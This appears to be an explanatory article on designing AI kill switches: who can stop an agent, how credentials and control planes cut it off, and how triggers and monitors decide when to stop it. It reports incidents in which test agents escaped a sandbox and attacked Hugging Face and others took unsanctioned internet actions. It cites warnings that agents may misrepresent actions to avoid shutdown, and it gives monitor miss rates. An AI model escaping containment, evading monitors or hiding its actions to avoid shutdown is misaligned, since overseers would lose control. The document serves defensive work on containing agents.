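# AI kill switches: why there is no single design standard, and how to match the switch to the agent

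## What an AI kill switch is and what a standard would have to settle

An AI kill switch is a mechanism that halts, isolates or disables an AI agent when the agent misbehaves. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools and accounts so that it can take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, as well as produce text. Several software companies now sell kill switches to businesses, but Stephen Bigelow, in a guide for the technology publisher TechTarget, finds "no single approach or overarching design standard" for them. He advises that a switch's sophistication should suit the agent and its value to the business.

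Bigelow may be right that nobody has written a design standard, but it could still be a mistake to let business value fill the gap. As starting points, he refers businesses to lists of common weaknesses in agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit, and to the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. These documents help a business decide what to worry about, but they are less useful to the engineer who has to build the switch.

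### An agent that issues refunds

One of Bigelow's examples is a customer-support agent that starts to issue refunds outside the company's policy. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. A language model receives the message and produces a reply that includes a request, in a fixed format, to refund $40 on a given order. The request does nothing until a second piece of software, the harness, passes it to a tool, in this case the shop's payment system, along with a credential, which is a key or token that proves the sender may move money. The payment system checks the credential and issues the refund without checking whether the parcel was really lost.

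Working agents have more parts than the one in the refund example, but the example is enough to show where a stop can go. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising guidance from six government cybersecurity agencies, lists a separate model, input stream, set of tools, permissions, data sources, memory and output stream for each agent in a group. A manager could type an instruction to stop issuing refunds, but the model receives that instruction as more text, which it may or may not follow. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that even a convincing instruction does little if the agent can still use its tools. Cancelling the credential works whatever the model writes next, because the next refund request will fail when it reaches the payment system.

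This is why Bigelow places the switch in a separate control plane, which is software that people or automatic rules use to command the agent and that the agent cannot change. He argues that an agent able to ignore a stop command will, as a matter of logic, always do so. That claim is stronger than his case requires, since many agents do stop when told. A business cannot know in advance which of its agents will obey when it matters, which seems reason enough to keep the switch out of their reach.

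### Three switches with one name

The operator is the company that runs the refund agent in its own business. The model usually comes from a different company, the provider, which develops or hosts it. The provider is subject to a government's authority. All three can stop the refund agent, and people use "kill switch" for each one's way of stopping it.

An operator's switch is the most precise. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, everything under a company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The security company CrowdStrike offers a tool that stops an agent where it runs, prevents it from launching again and cuts it off from the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. With such a switch,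 the shop could stop refunds and keep its delivery-tracking agent running. Both descriptions come from the vendors, and neither article includes an independent test.

The operator cannot stop agents outside its own systems. It can refuse a login from a supplier's agent, but it cannot shut that agent down. It also cannot stop an agent that an employee set up without telling anyone. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, therefore advises IT teams to manage the agents they control and to keep other people's agents out with ordinary defences such as attack detection.

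A provider's switch acts on the model. When the provider stops serving a model, every agent that depends on it loses the component that decides what to do next, in thousands of unrelated businesses at once. A provider can also close a single customer's account, which affects only that customer. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. The provider's switch leaves the refund agent's payment key valid, so anything else that has the key can still spend money. It also cannot stop people from running a model on their own machines if they have already downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

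When a government uses a kill switch, it orders someone else to stop the system. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for every customer, not just foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The week before, the government had let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

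A shop whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent for nearly three weeks, however well it behaved. The legal basis for the suspension was export control. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in how the United States uses those powers. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, would create a dedicated power to order shutdowns. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics of the danger and had no transparent statutory process behind it, but did not object to governments being able to block unsafe deployments.

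| Switch | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's | One request, session or agent, or all the agents in its own business | Agents that the operator does not run or does not know about |
| Provider's | A hosted model, for one customer or for all | Valid credentials in the operator's systems; copies of the model on other people's machines |
| Government's order | Whatever the company under the order is able to stop | Models and companies beyond the government's jurisdiction |

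No combination of these amounts to a button that stops all AI. Axios notes that capable systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that anyone trying to shut it down would first have to find all of it. Rebholz compares the idea to switching off the internet worldwide. The nearest thing to a universal switch is a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would cut off the computing power. The think tank concedes that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to ensure every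 cutting-edge chip carried the mechanism.

The press has caused some confusion by also using "kill switch" for a pledge that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to halt development of their most advanced models if the models passed certain risk thresholds. Camden Swita of the software company New Relic objected, in PYMNTS's *AI Firms Agree to ‘Kill Switch’ Policy, Raising Concerns and Questions*, that the pledge was only "a soft pact". His objection was fair, because a promise about future research does not stop an agent that is already running.

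### July 2026

Interest in these questions may have spread beyond specialists because of an incident at OpenAI, which was the provider, the operator and the owner of the test environment. The company was testing its models' hacking skills, with safeguards reduced, when agents escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test run was not required. The alert that led to a stop came on 19 July, and containment followed on 20 July. On 29 July staff shut down one more version of the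 model family that they had missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said that OpenAI's account left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

### Six questions for a standard

In June, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but had not settled questions such as who decides whether to stop them and on what evidence. A design standard would have to answer six such questions.

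1. What triggers a stop? For the refund agent it could be a single payment above a limit, an unusual number of payments in an hour, or an employee's suspicion. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it", and that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time.

2. Who may order it? If the agent came inside software that the shop bought, IT Brew asks, does the button belong to the vendor or to the shop's chief information officer? OpenAI promised after the incident to clarify "decision rights" over pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their return.

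3. What is cut off? The answer could be the one conversation, the agent, every agent that shares its credentials, or the model underneath.

4. How fast? Bigelow wants results in fractions of a second. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes after a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm, failing which they are expected to pause the activity. The two figures are less far apart than they look, because Bigelow is timing the machinery after the command and OpenAI is timing the people before it. A standard would have to say when the clock starts.

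5. What state is left? The agent may have ordered a refund that the bank has not yet settled. Someone has to be able to find that refund and either finish it or undo it, or the customer is paid twice or not at all.

6. How is it tested? Bigelow recommends shutdown drills on agents in production, to measure the response time, verify that the credentials are dead and check that the agent cannot get round the switch. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the drill must include agents working as a team, since tests of one agent at a time can miss what several do together.

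The answers constrain one another. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a slow leak of money will also cause more false stops, where the agent was behaving properly. A very fast stop leaves less time to finish the refund in progress. A document that settled only two or three of the six questions would therefore leave builders to guess at the rest, and their guesses would differ.

### What counts as a standard

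People who disagree about whether standards for kill switches already exist are often talking about different kinds of document. A technical specification states measurable properties of a product and how to test them, so that engineers can build to it independently and others can check their work. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. A control catalogue lists safeguards that an auditor can compare with what a company has in place. Voluntary guidance is advice that an organisation may ignore without penalty. A law binds the companies it covers, though legislators often leave the engineering detail to others.

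JetStream Security, which sells a kill switch and so has an interest in the claim, says in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) that regulators and standards bodies have "quietly converged". It cites the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as all expecting organisations to be able to stop an AI system. These are a law, a piece of voluntary guidance and a management-system standard, and none of them is a technical specification for a kill switch.

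A typical catalogue entry shows how much that omission matters. The widely used Secure Controls Framework has an entry for kill switches, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*. It calls for mechanisms that let authorised people "immediately halt or disable AI agent activity in case of unexpected behavior or harm". This partly specifies who may order a stop and on what grounds, but "immediately" could mean Bigelow's fraction of a second or OpenAI's half hour. The entry doesn't specify what to cut off, what state to leave or how to test the result. An organisation could therefore satisfy it with either a red button on a dashboard or a well-rehearsed control plane.

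Government agencies have been fairly open about the gap. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting agents. Its main instruction, as quoted by the software company TinyFish, is that "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency gains. The guidance supports Bigelow on the facts but fits less well with his advice to size the switch by what the agent is worth, because that advice starts from the efficiency gains.

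## How an agent is stopped and what the stop leaves behind

An operator can contain an agent by slowing it down, switching off every agent in the company, or taking a measure in between. TechTarget advises having a range of these measures ready, because a slight drift in an agent's data or an unplanned bill does not justify halting the whole system. Milder measures keep more of the business running and are easier to reverse, but they leave the agent with more ways to do harm. They therefore suit cases where the operator already has a fair idea of what is wrong.

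### From a slowdown to a full stop

Suppose the shop's refund agent starts approving refunds that company policy forbids. Its requests reach the payment system through a gateway, software that checks and forwards traffic between the agent and all other systems.

To slow the agent, the control plane sends the gateway a lower limit, perhaps cutting the agent from fifty refunds an hour to five. The agent keeps all its access and still issues bad refunds, but fewer of them, which gives staff time to read the conversations. Raising the limit undoes the slowdown. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance issued in May with CISA and other partners, also recommends rate limits, to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones.

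The shop could instead withdraw the refund tool. The control plane either sets the gateway to reject this agent's refund requests or has the payment system remove the agent's permission to make them. Refunds stop, but the agent keeps answering questions and tracking parcels, and the operator can restore the permission later. The model may still tell customers that their refunds are coming unless the harness reports each failed request to it. If the agent can also issue vouchers, it may start issuing those instead, so the operator has to withdraw every tool that can cause the same harm.

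A quarantine suspends one session, task or queue. For example, the control plane makes the harness freeze the conversation with a customer whose messages seem to have set off the bad refunds. That conversation's history and unsent requests stay in place for someone to inspect, and other customers notice nothing. According to TechTarget, staff can lift the suspension once they have corrected the problem, or restore the affected files and records to an earlier state. A quarantine helps less if the fault lies in the agent's instructions or in the model, because the next conversation will reproduce it. A circuit breaker, an automatic rule tied to a measured limit, can apply any of these three measures without waiting for a person.

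A request to revoke a credential goes to whoever issued it, which may be the shop's own identity system or the payment company. The issuer marks the key as invalid, and later requests that use it fail, whichever program sends them. The agent's process keeps running and can still do anything that needs no credential or a different one. There may be many credentials to cancel. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that a list from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes API keys, which identify a program to a service; OAuth grants, through which a user lets a program act on their behalf; SSH keys, which open remote machines; and sessions that are already logged in. To reverse a revocation safely, the operator issues a new key, since someone may have copied the old one. If several agents share a key, revoking it to stop one cuts off access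 for all of them.

A hard stop combines revocation with a shutdown command to the machines that run the agent. TechTarget describes it as ending the agent's network connections and containers, the sealed packages in which the software runs, and cancelling its API access and cryptographic keys. Every conversation ends, including legitimate ones, and the agent loses anything it held only in working memory. Tasks it had already handed to other systems continue. To reverse the stop, operators restart the agent from a saved configuration with new credentials, then check what it left unfinished.

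To stop every agent at once, the company sends the same orders to all its machines and accounts, or blocks all agent traffic at the gateway. A manual button typically does this, and TechTarget regards it as a last resort. The shop loses its working delivery-tracking agent along with the faulty one, and an agent missing from the control plane's records may keep running. Recovery is likely to be slower than after any other kind of stop, because agents that rely on one another have to restart in the right order. If one agent checks refunds before another issues them, the checker has to be working first.

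### Why ending the process is not enough

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to Turner, the agency wants every organisation to be able to "pull the plug" on its agents at once, and warns that killing the AI process may not be enough. It also calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

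The process contains little more than the harness, an ordinary program that passes messages between the model and the tools in a loop. Ending the process stops that loop on one machine, but much of what the loop started can outlast it.

Credentials stay valid until they expire or someone cancels them, so another program with a copy can go on using them. Cancellation may not take effect everywhere at once, because some services check an agent's rights only when it first connects, and others accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a support agent that keeps relying on permissions stored from an earlier check after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.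 The guidance recommends checking authorisation centrally at each request and using credentials that expire when the job is complete.

The agent may also have started sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that operators cannot always see them. A sub-agent can run as a separate process on a different machine, so ending its parent does not necessarily end it. To find it, the operator needs a record of which rights each agent passed on and to which agent. The guidance calls for such records and for an expiry time on every delegation, so that even a sub-agent nobody had found would eventually lose its delegated rights.

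Jobs in another system's queue no longer depend on the agent. If the agent schedules 200 refunds at five o'clock for processing at midnight, and the shop ends the agent's process at six, the refunds can still go out. To stop them, someone has to remove them from the queue, or the payment system has to check the agent's authority again before it processes each one.

A stopped agent may start again. Companies commonly run software that restarts crashed programs, and it can also restart an agent that was deliberately killed unless the operator changes the setting for how many copies should be running. Copies may also exist elsewhere. In July, OpenAI staff had to shut down a version of the company's test model nine days after they had contained the others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of approved agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are running,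 and denying access to any agent or key that is not on it. A relaunched copy would be denied access once the operator had removed the agent's identity from the register.

The NCSC's two cuts deal with several of the things that outlast a stop. Cutting off the model leaves a sub-agent unable to choose its next step, and cutting off the network prevents a relaunched copy from reaching an outside payment system even if its token still works. Neither cut stops the 200 refunds scheduled for midnight, because the payment system already has them.

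The operator can cut connections more easily if it has kept the parts of the system separate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises separating the place where the agent runs from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, and the strictest, according to Turner, has no external network access and a locally hosted model. That arrangement confines the agent best but leaves no outside connection to the model to cut, so the operator has to be able to stop the local model service instead, preferably with a command that does not pass through the agent's own machine.

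The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used these layers in a July 2026 incident in which agents in one of its evaluations took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute ended the tests and quarantined their environments, then disabled access to the models for all users later the same day. AISI says the incident was contained roughly one hour after it was discovered.

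### What three products cut off

CrowdStrike, MuleSoft and JetStream each sell a product they describe as a way to stop agents, but the products act at different points. The middle column of the table lists the companies' own claims, and the last column lists questions they leave unanswered for a buyer.

| Product | What the company says it cuts off | What a buyer would need to ask |
|---|---|---|
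| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | The agent's activity at the gateway, its ability to relaunch on chosen machines, and its access to the company network | When will it also stop the agent on the machine where it runs? |
| MuleSoft's switch | One request, one session, one agent, or everything under the company's account | Does it cancel credentials that the agent can use outside MuleSoft? |
| JetStream's AI Kill Switch | One agent's access rights and the components tied to it, while other agents keep running | What happens if two agents share an account? |

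CrowdStrike launched its product on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike's announcement says the software stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the laptop or server that hosts the agent. The headline claim that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs therefore describes a planned feature, and DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists endpoint termination as "planned next".

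CrowdStrike explains why this difference matters in a companion release aimed at its competitors. The company argues that tools which only watch the network cannot stop an action, because the agent executes on the endpoint, and that they lose visibility when an agent runs a local model. The same objection seems to apply to CrowdStrike's own kill switch, which so far works at the gateway. CrowdStrike has other controls on the endpoint, including one that, according to its product page, limits which agents may run on machines it manages. That could prevent a relaunch, which is different from ending a process already under way. The gateway was still only promised when the wider product came out in September, but it was on sale by November, so the endpoint function may well follow.

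JetStream's precision depends on how its customers have set up their agents. Help Net Security reports that, according to the company, each agent carries its own entitlements, so the switch can revoke only those. It also reports that the action is reversible. For a shop with a separate account for every agent, this is close to the credential revocation described above. A shop that runs its refund and delivery agents on one shared account would first have to give each agent its own.

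MuleSoft's range of scopes, as Axios described it, would let the refund shop start with a quarantine and escalate. Other vendors bundle the measures differently, so a company that asks its suppliers for "a kill switch" could receive any of several combinations. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a Straiker product that can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline, and a Trust3 AI product that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

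### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Each of these measures works only if the agent cannot undo it. A typed instruction does not meet this condition, because the model may not follow it or may lose it during a long task. Models work with a limited amount of text at a time, so on long tasks the harness compresses older text to make room. Turner reports the NCSC's concern that important constraints can disappear in the process. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and warns against relying on prompts alone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that an AI system may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

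The control plane also has to be separate from the agent's accounts and machines. If the refund agent can log in to the server that hosts the control plane, the two are not really separate. The danger is greater for an agent that manages a company's computers, because its ordinary duties may include restarting services and changing permissions. An operator can check for this by listing everything the agent's credentials allow it to change and confirming that the list excludes the control plane, gateway rules, identity system and logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre covers part of this with its rule that agents should not be able to modify their own privileges.

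The NCSC also warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks on their configuration. A control inside the agent can still be useful as one of those layers. CrowdStrike sells "hooks" that run inside popular coding agents and inspect users' requests. The company says hooks of this kind miss the model's response and cannot catch every action. They can filter requests, but the operator needs a separate way to stop the agent.

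### When the control plane loses contact

A switch outside the agent usually has to reach it over a network, which can fail. The operator must decide beforehand what the agent should do if it loses contact with the control plane. TechTarget recommends a locked, blocked or limited mode. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that agents should stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain situations generally.

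One way to build a stop is to make the agent's permission to act expire. For example, the control plane grants a refund agent five minutes of authority at a time and keeps renewing it. If the renewals stop, the authority lapses and the gateway rejects further refunds, even if no one sends a stop command. The gateway should track the time, since the agent might ignore its own clock.

Locking means that a fault in the control plane also disables every agent that depends on it. A ten-minute outage would halt all of the shop's agents even though none had misbehaved, and anyone who could block the renewals could shut the business down on purpose. The more agents a company runs, the more it has to spend on backup servers and a second network path to keep the control plane available.

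Letting the agent keep running avoids those interruptions, but it makes the switch unusable when the switch may be needed most. An attack can both break the network and make the agent misbehave, and a misbehaving agent can itself bring down the network by flooding it with traffic. The operator might even cause the loss of contact, because the NCSC advises cutting the agent's network access during an incident. If the stop command travels over the same connection, it will not arrive. An agent built to carry on when out of contact would then keep working with whatever it could still reach.

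Shorter grants limit the losses from a faulty agent but make it more likely that an outage will stop a working one. Suppose the faulty agent issues a $40 refund every ten seconds. With five-minute grants, it can issue up to 30 more refunds after contact fails, for a total of $1,200. One-minute grants cut that to $240, but any interruption longer than a minute stops the agent. The shop could reasonably accept either figure. It could also choose a limited mode, in which the agent keeps answering questions during an outage while its refund requests wait for a person. This seems the best default for many business agents, since it pauses only the actions where mistakes are expensive.

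Stopping an agent that controls something physical can itself cause harm. If the agent regulates the temperature of a cold store, leaving its last command in force could spoil the stock, so locking the agent is acceptable only if a thermostat or another simple device takes over. The operator is looking for a safe state, in which the stopped system and the work it had begun do no further harm. Machine builders face a similar choice between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to rest first.

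### A refund already on its way

Even with a perfect switch, a stop can arrive just after an instruction has gone out. For example, the refund agent might send an instruction to pay $40 one second before the shop triggers a hard stop.

Killing the agent does not affect a refund instruction it has already sent. If the instruction is still queued at the gateway, it is within the shop's own systems, and staff can delete it or hold it for review. If the payment company has accepted it but not yet moved the money, the shop may be able to cancel, depending on the company's rules and how much time is left. Once the money has reached the customer, the refund is complete. Some payment methods let the sender request a recall, but the request may fail, and the shop may have to ask the customer for the money or write it off.

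The most troublesome case is when the shop does not know which of these applies. The payment company may have accepted the instruction before the hard stop destroyed the process waiting for the reply, leaving the shop's order record with no refund. If a restarted agent or an employee sees that record and tries again, the customer gets $80 because the refund is paid twice.

A well-established remedy is to have the harness attach a unique reference to each refund before sending it, and save the reference somewhere that will survive a hard stop. If the payment company receives the same reference again, it returns the result of the first attempt and pays nothing more. A restarted agent has to reuse the refund's original reference, because the payment company could treat a new one as a separate refund and pay again.

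TechTarget suggests that a transaction stopped midway might be rolled back, with the loss of only some of its data. This is a fair description of a single database, which can save a group of changes all together or not at all. But a refund is recorded by both the shop and the payment company, and the shop cannot roll back the payment company's records. After a stop, the shop has to compare the two sets of records for the whole period in which the agent was misbehaving and settle each mismatch.

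The shop could avoid some of the mismatches by letting the agent finish the current refund and accept no more. That adds at most one bad payment of $40, which is probably cheaper than tracing an uncertain one. When an agent sends $400,000 to suppliers, a bad payment would cost more than the tracing, so the operator should cut the agent off at once and accept the paperwork. Holding such payments for human approval would be better still, because fewer irreversible instructions would be in transit when the stop comes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having a person approve the high-impact ones in advance.

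### Rolling back and carrying on by hand

People use "rollback" both for restoring the agent and for undoing what it did. An operator that has kept earlier versions of the agent's instructions, software and settings can reliably return them to a version that worked. TechTarget recommends restarting the agent's whole environment rather than cleaning up errors inside it. The agent's memory needs to be restored too. If the agent stored a false rule from a customer's message, such as "refunds over $100 need no receipt", a fresh process that loads the old memory will follow that rule again. In TechTarget's example of a coding agent caught up in a malware attack, the switch therefore invalidates the agent's stored context, as well as blocking access to the code and replacing the secret keys.

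Undoing the agent's work is harder, because other people have been working at the same time. The shop could restore its order database to noon, before the trouble began, but it would lose every genuine order since then. It will usually have to reverse the agent's changes one by one, which requires a log of what each record contained before the agent altered it. Some effects cannot be reversed. The shop can apologize for a mistaken email, but it cannot recall customer data that the agent has sent to a stranger.

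Customers still expect their refunds while the agent is off. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks for designs that keep part of the service going when some functions fail. For the shop, that might mean a form that adds refund requests to a list for staff. Staff need their own logins to the payment system, because revoking the agent's credential would lock out anyone who shared it. The shop also needs enough staff time. If the agent handled 300 refunds a day and an employee can handle ten an hour, the fallback takes 30 hours of work for each day of the stop. A shop may manage that for a day or two. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and an operator relying on it would have needed temporary staff or a second model already tested with the agent.

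A stop at three in the morning could leave the refund list untouched until staff arrive. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are on hand, and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

### Evidence and restart

A stop can destroy the evidence needed to explain it. Ending a container may erase the agent's working memory and any files it had not saved elsewhere. A quarantine preserves them, which is a reason to prefer it when the agent can do no more harm while quarantined. An operator that has to use a hard stop should copy the agent's records to another system while the agent is running.

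According to Turner, the NCSC advises organisations to keep the agent's transcripts and traces together with access logs, proxy activity and network traffic from the surrounding environment. Where possible, nobody should be able to alter these records. The transcripts record what the model wrote, and the surrounding logs record what reached other systems. An investigator needs both, because a model's statement that it issued a refund is poor evidence that it did.

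The Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates the need to protect logs with an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. It also cautions that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs will look legitimate. For the refund agent, a log entry that reads only "refund agent paid $40" would be of little help. The entry should also identify the conversation that led to the payment and the person or program that started that conversation.

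The switch needs its own log. TechTarget suggests recording which switch someone used, when and why, and which users and systems it affected. CrowdStrike and JetStream say their products keep such a record. For the payment problem above, the exact time of the stop is probably the most useful entry, because staff can use it to decide which refunds to check first.

Before restarting the agent, the operator has to be sure that the stop worked. Homeland Security News Wire describes a stand-down drill, which checks that a stopped agent can no longer reach any system and is taking no further action. The same check is useful after a real stop. Staff can try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, look for sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and watch the network for traffic from unknown copies.

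TechTarget's examples also suggest conditions for letting an agent return. A financial agent that has been misrouting transactions stays cut off until staff have restored the last configuration known to work and completed a further investigation. An approvals agent whose permissions have grown too broad starts again with no permissions, and someone must authorise each one anew. Reversing that agent's revocation in one step would restore the same access with which it went wrong, so the reversible stops that JetStream advertises are not always an advantage.

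The refund agent could therefore return with a new credential and a limit of, say, $20 per refund, handling one queue while an employee approves each payment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends gradually increasing new agents' access and autonomy in this way, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. This advice applies at least as much to an agent that has just failed. If the shop cannot find the cause of the bad refunds, it could keep the $20 limit indefinitely, or leave refunds to its staff and let the agent track parcels.

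## What triggers a stop, who may order it and how fast it must work

Before the shop can stop its refund agent, a person or an automatic rule has to detect that the refunds are wrong. An automatic rule can flag activity that crosses a preset limit or behaviour that looks wrong, and these two kinds of rule fail in different ways.

### Fixed limits

The shop might set its gateway to refuse any refund over $200, to suspend the agent after 50 refunds in an hour, or to reject any attempt to change a customer's bank details. TechTarget also mentions spending limits on tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Such checks are fast and give the same answer every time, and an engineer can test one by requesting a refund of $201. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* argues that every action should have to match an explicit list of permitted operations, because a model's output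 is probabilistic and the layer that carries it out should be deterministic.

An agent can still do harm without crossing a limit. One that issues 49 wrong refunds an hour never trips the breaker. It could also send one customer another customer's address, because the rules allow it to send replies and the harm is in the content. *Sapien* (2026) measures how many attacks such rules can block, using 212 attacks that need the same tools as the user's own task and assuming that a hijacked agent will do anything the rules allow. A list of permitted tools blocked 32.4% of the attacks. Sapien, which sets more detailed rules for each task, blocked 64.6%, and most of the attacks it missed worked through content such as files and messages.

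Tighter rules stop more attacks but also more legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applied strict rules to agents' tool calls in seven kinds of work. Outside medicine, where the rules denied a basic registration step, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%. Success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

Fixed limits cause most of their false stops when the business changes and nobody updates the limits. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle, 200 customers may be entitled to refunds within the hour, and a breaker set at 50 refunds will halt the agent when customers most need it.

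### Judgements about behaviour

Anomaly detection records what an agent normally does and flags departures. Sweet Security sells a product that blocks such departures, using a baseline drawn from more than a billion events a day, according to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time*. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew to look for sudden rises in call rates, unusually large data requests and repeated permission denials. These signals can reveal faults that nobody wrote a rule for. They are less useful if the agent was already faulty when the software learned its normal behaviour, or if the agent's behaviour drifts slowly.

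False stops are likely whenever a healthy agent does something new. Sophos, another security company, found that ordinary AI agents on its customers' Windows machines set off its blocking rules. Agents install software and try one workaround after another when something fails, much as intruders do.

An AI monitor is a second model that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and judges whether they fit the task. In principle it could tell a kettle recall from a refund scam. Anthropic uses one to approve or block its coding agent's actions, after incidents such as agents deleting stored code because they misread an instruction. According to Backslash Security, which cites Anthropic's data, the monitor wrongly blocks legitimate work 0.4% of the time and misses 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

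Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch. Axios reports that Anthropic ran a different monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight attacks every time, 20 never, and the other 12 only on some runs.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tested a monitor that checks a coding agent's requests to the operating system and found that it wrongly denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. If the errors are independent, a task of 20 calls has about an even chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor that shut down the agent at each alarm would wrongly stop about half of these tasks. AgentBouncer's monitor refuses only the suspicious operation, and agents completed 74.71% of their coding tasks with it and 74.12% without it. The monitor let 36 of 340 attacks succeed.

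The shop can therefore use a sensitive trigger if the trigger only refuses one refund or quarantines one conversation. It should require stronger evidence before a hard stop. A fixed limit suits boundaries that the agent should never cross, and a monitor can watch for harm within them.

### Who may press the switch

Some faults will get past every automatic rule, so someone needs the authority to stop the agent. The agent's owner, perhaps the head of customer service, knows what a normal day of refunds looks like, but may wait too long because the owner also has to deal with the queue that builds up while the agent is off. The security team can watch around the clock and revoke credentials, but an analyst who sees a series of valid payments may not know that the parcels arrived. A warehouse clerk may notice the problem first, because the goods that customers claim to have returned are not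 on the shelves.

It seems sensible to let many people pause an agent and only a few restart it. The clerk could quarantine the refund queue, and the security team could revoke the agent's credentials. Restarting it would require both the owner and the security team. If the clerk quarantines the queue by mistake, some customers wait an hour for their money. The clerk should not be able to stop every agent in the company, because one mistake would then do far more harm.

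Asking someone to approve each action is a poor substitute for giving them the authority to order a stop. Backslash Security reports that people approve 93% of the requests from Anthropic's coding agent, often without reading them. A person can consider a few important requests more carefully than hundreds of routine ones.

The provider may also stop the agent without consulting the shop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews customers' agents when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. Depending on the type of connection, it can block the conversation or only send an alert, and it does not cover one of OpenAI's older interfaces. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that an action may finish before the monitor reacts. There is no general way to resume a blocked conversation, so the shop needs a plan for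 stops it did not order. It also needs its own trigger, because a provider is unlikely to know which customers deserve a refund.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

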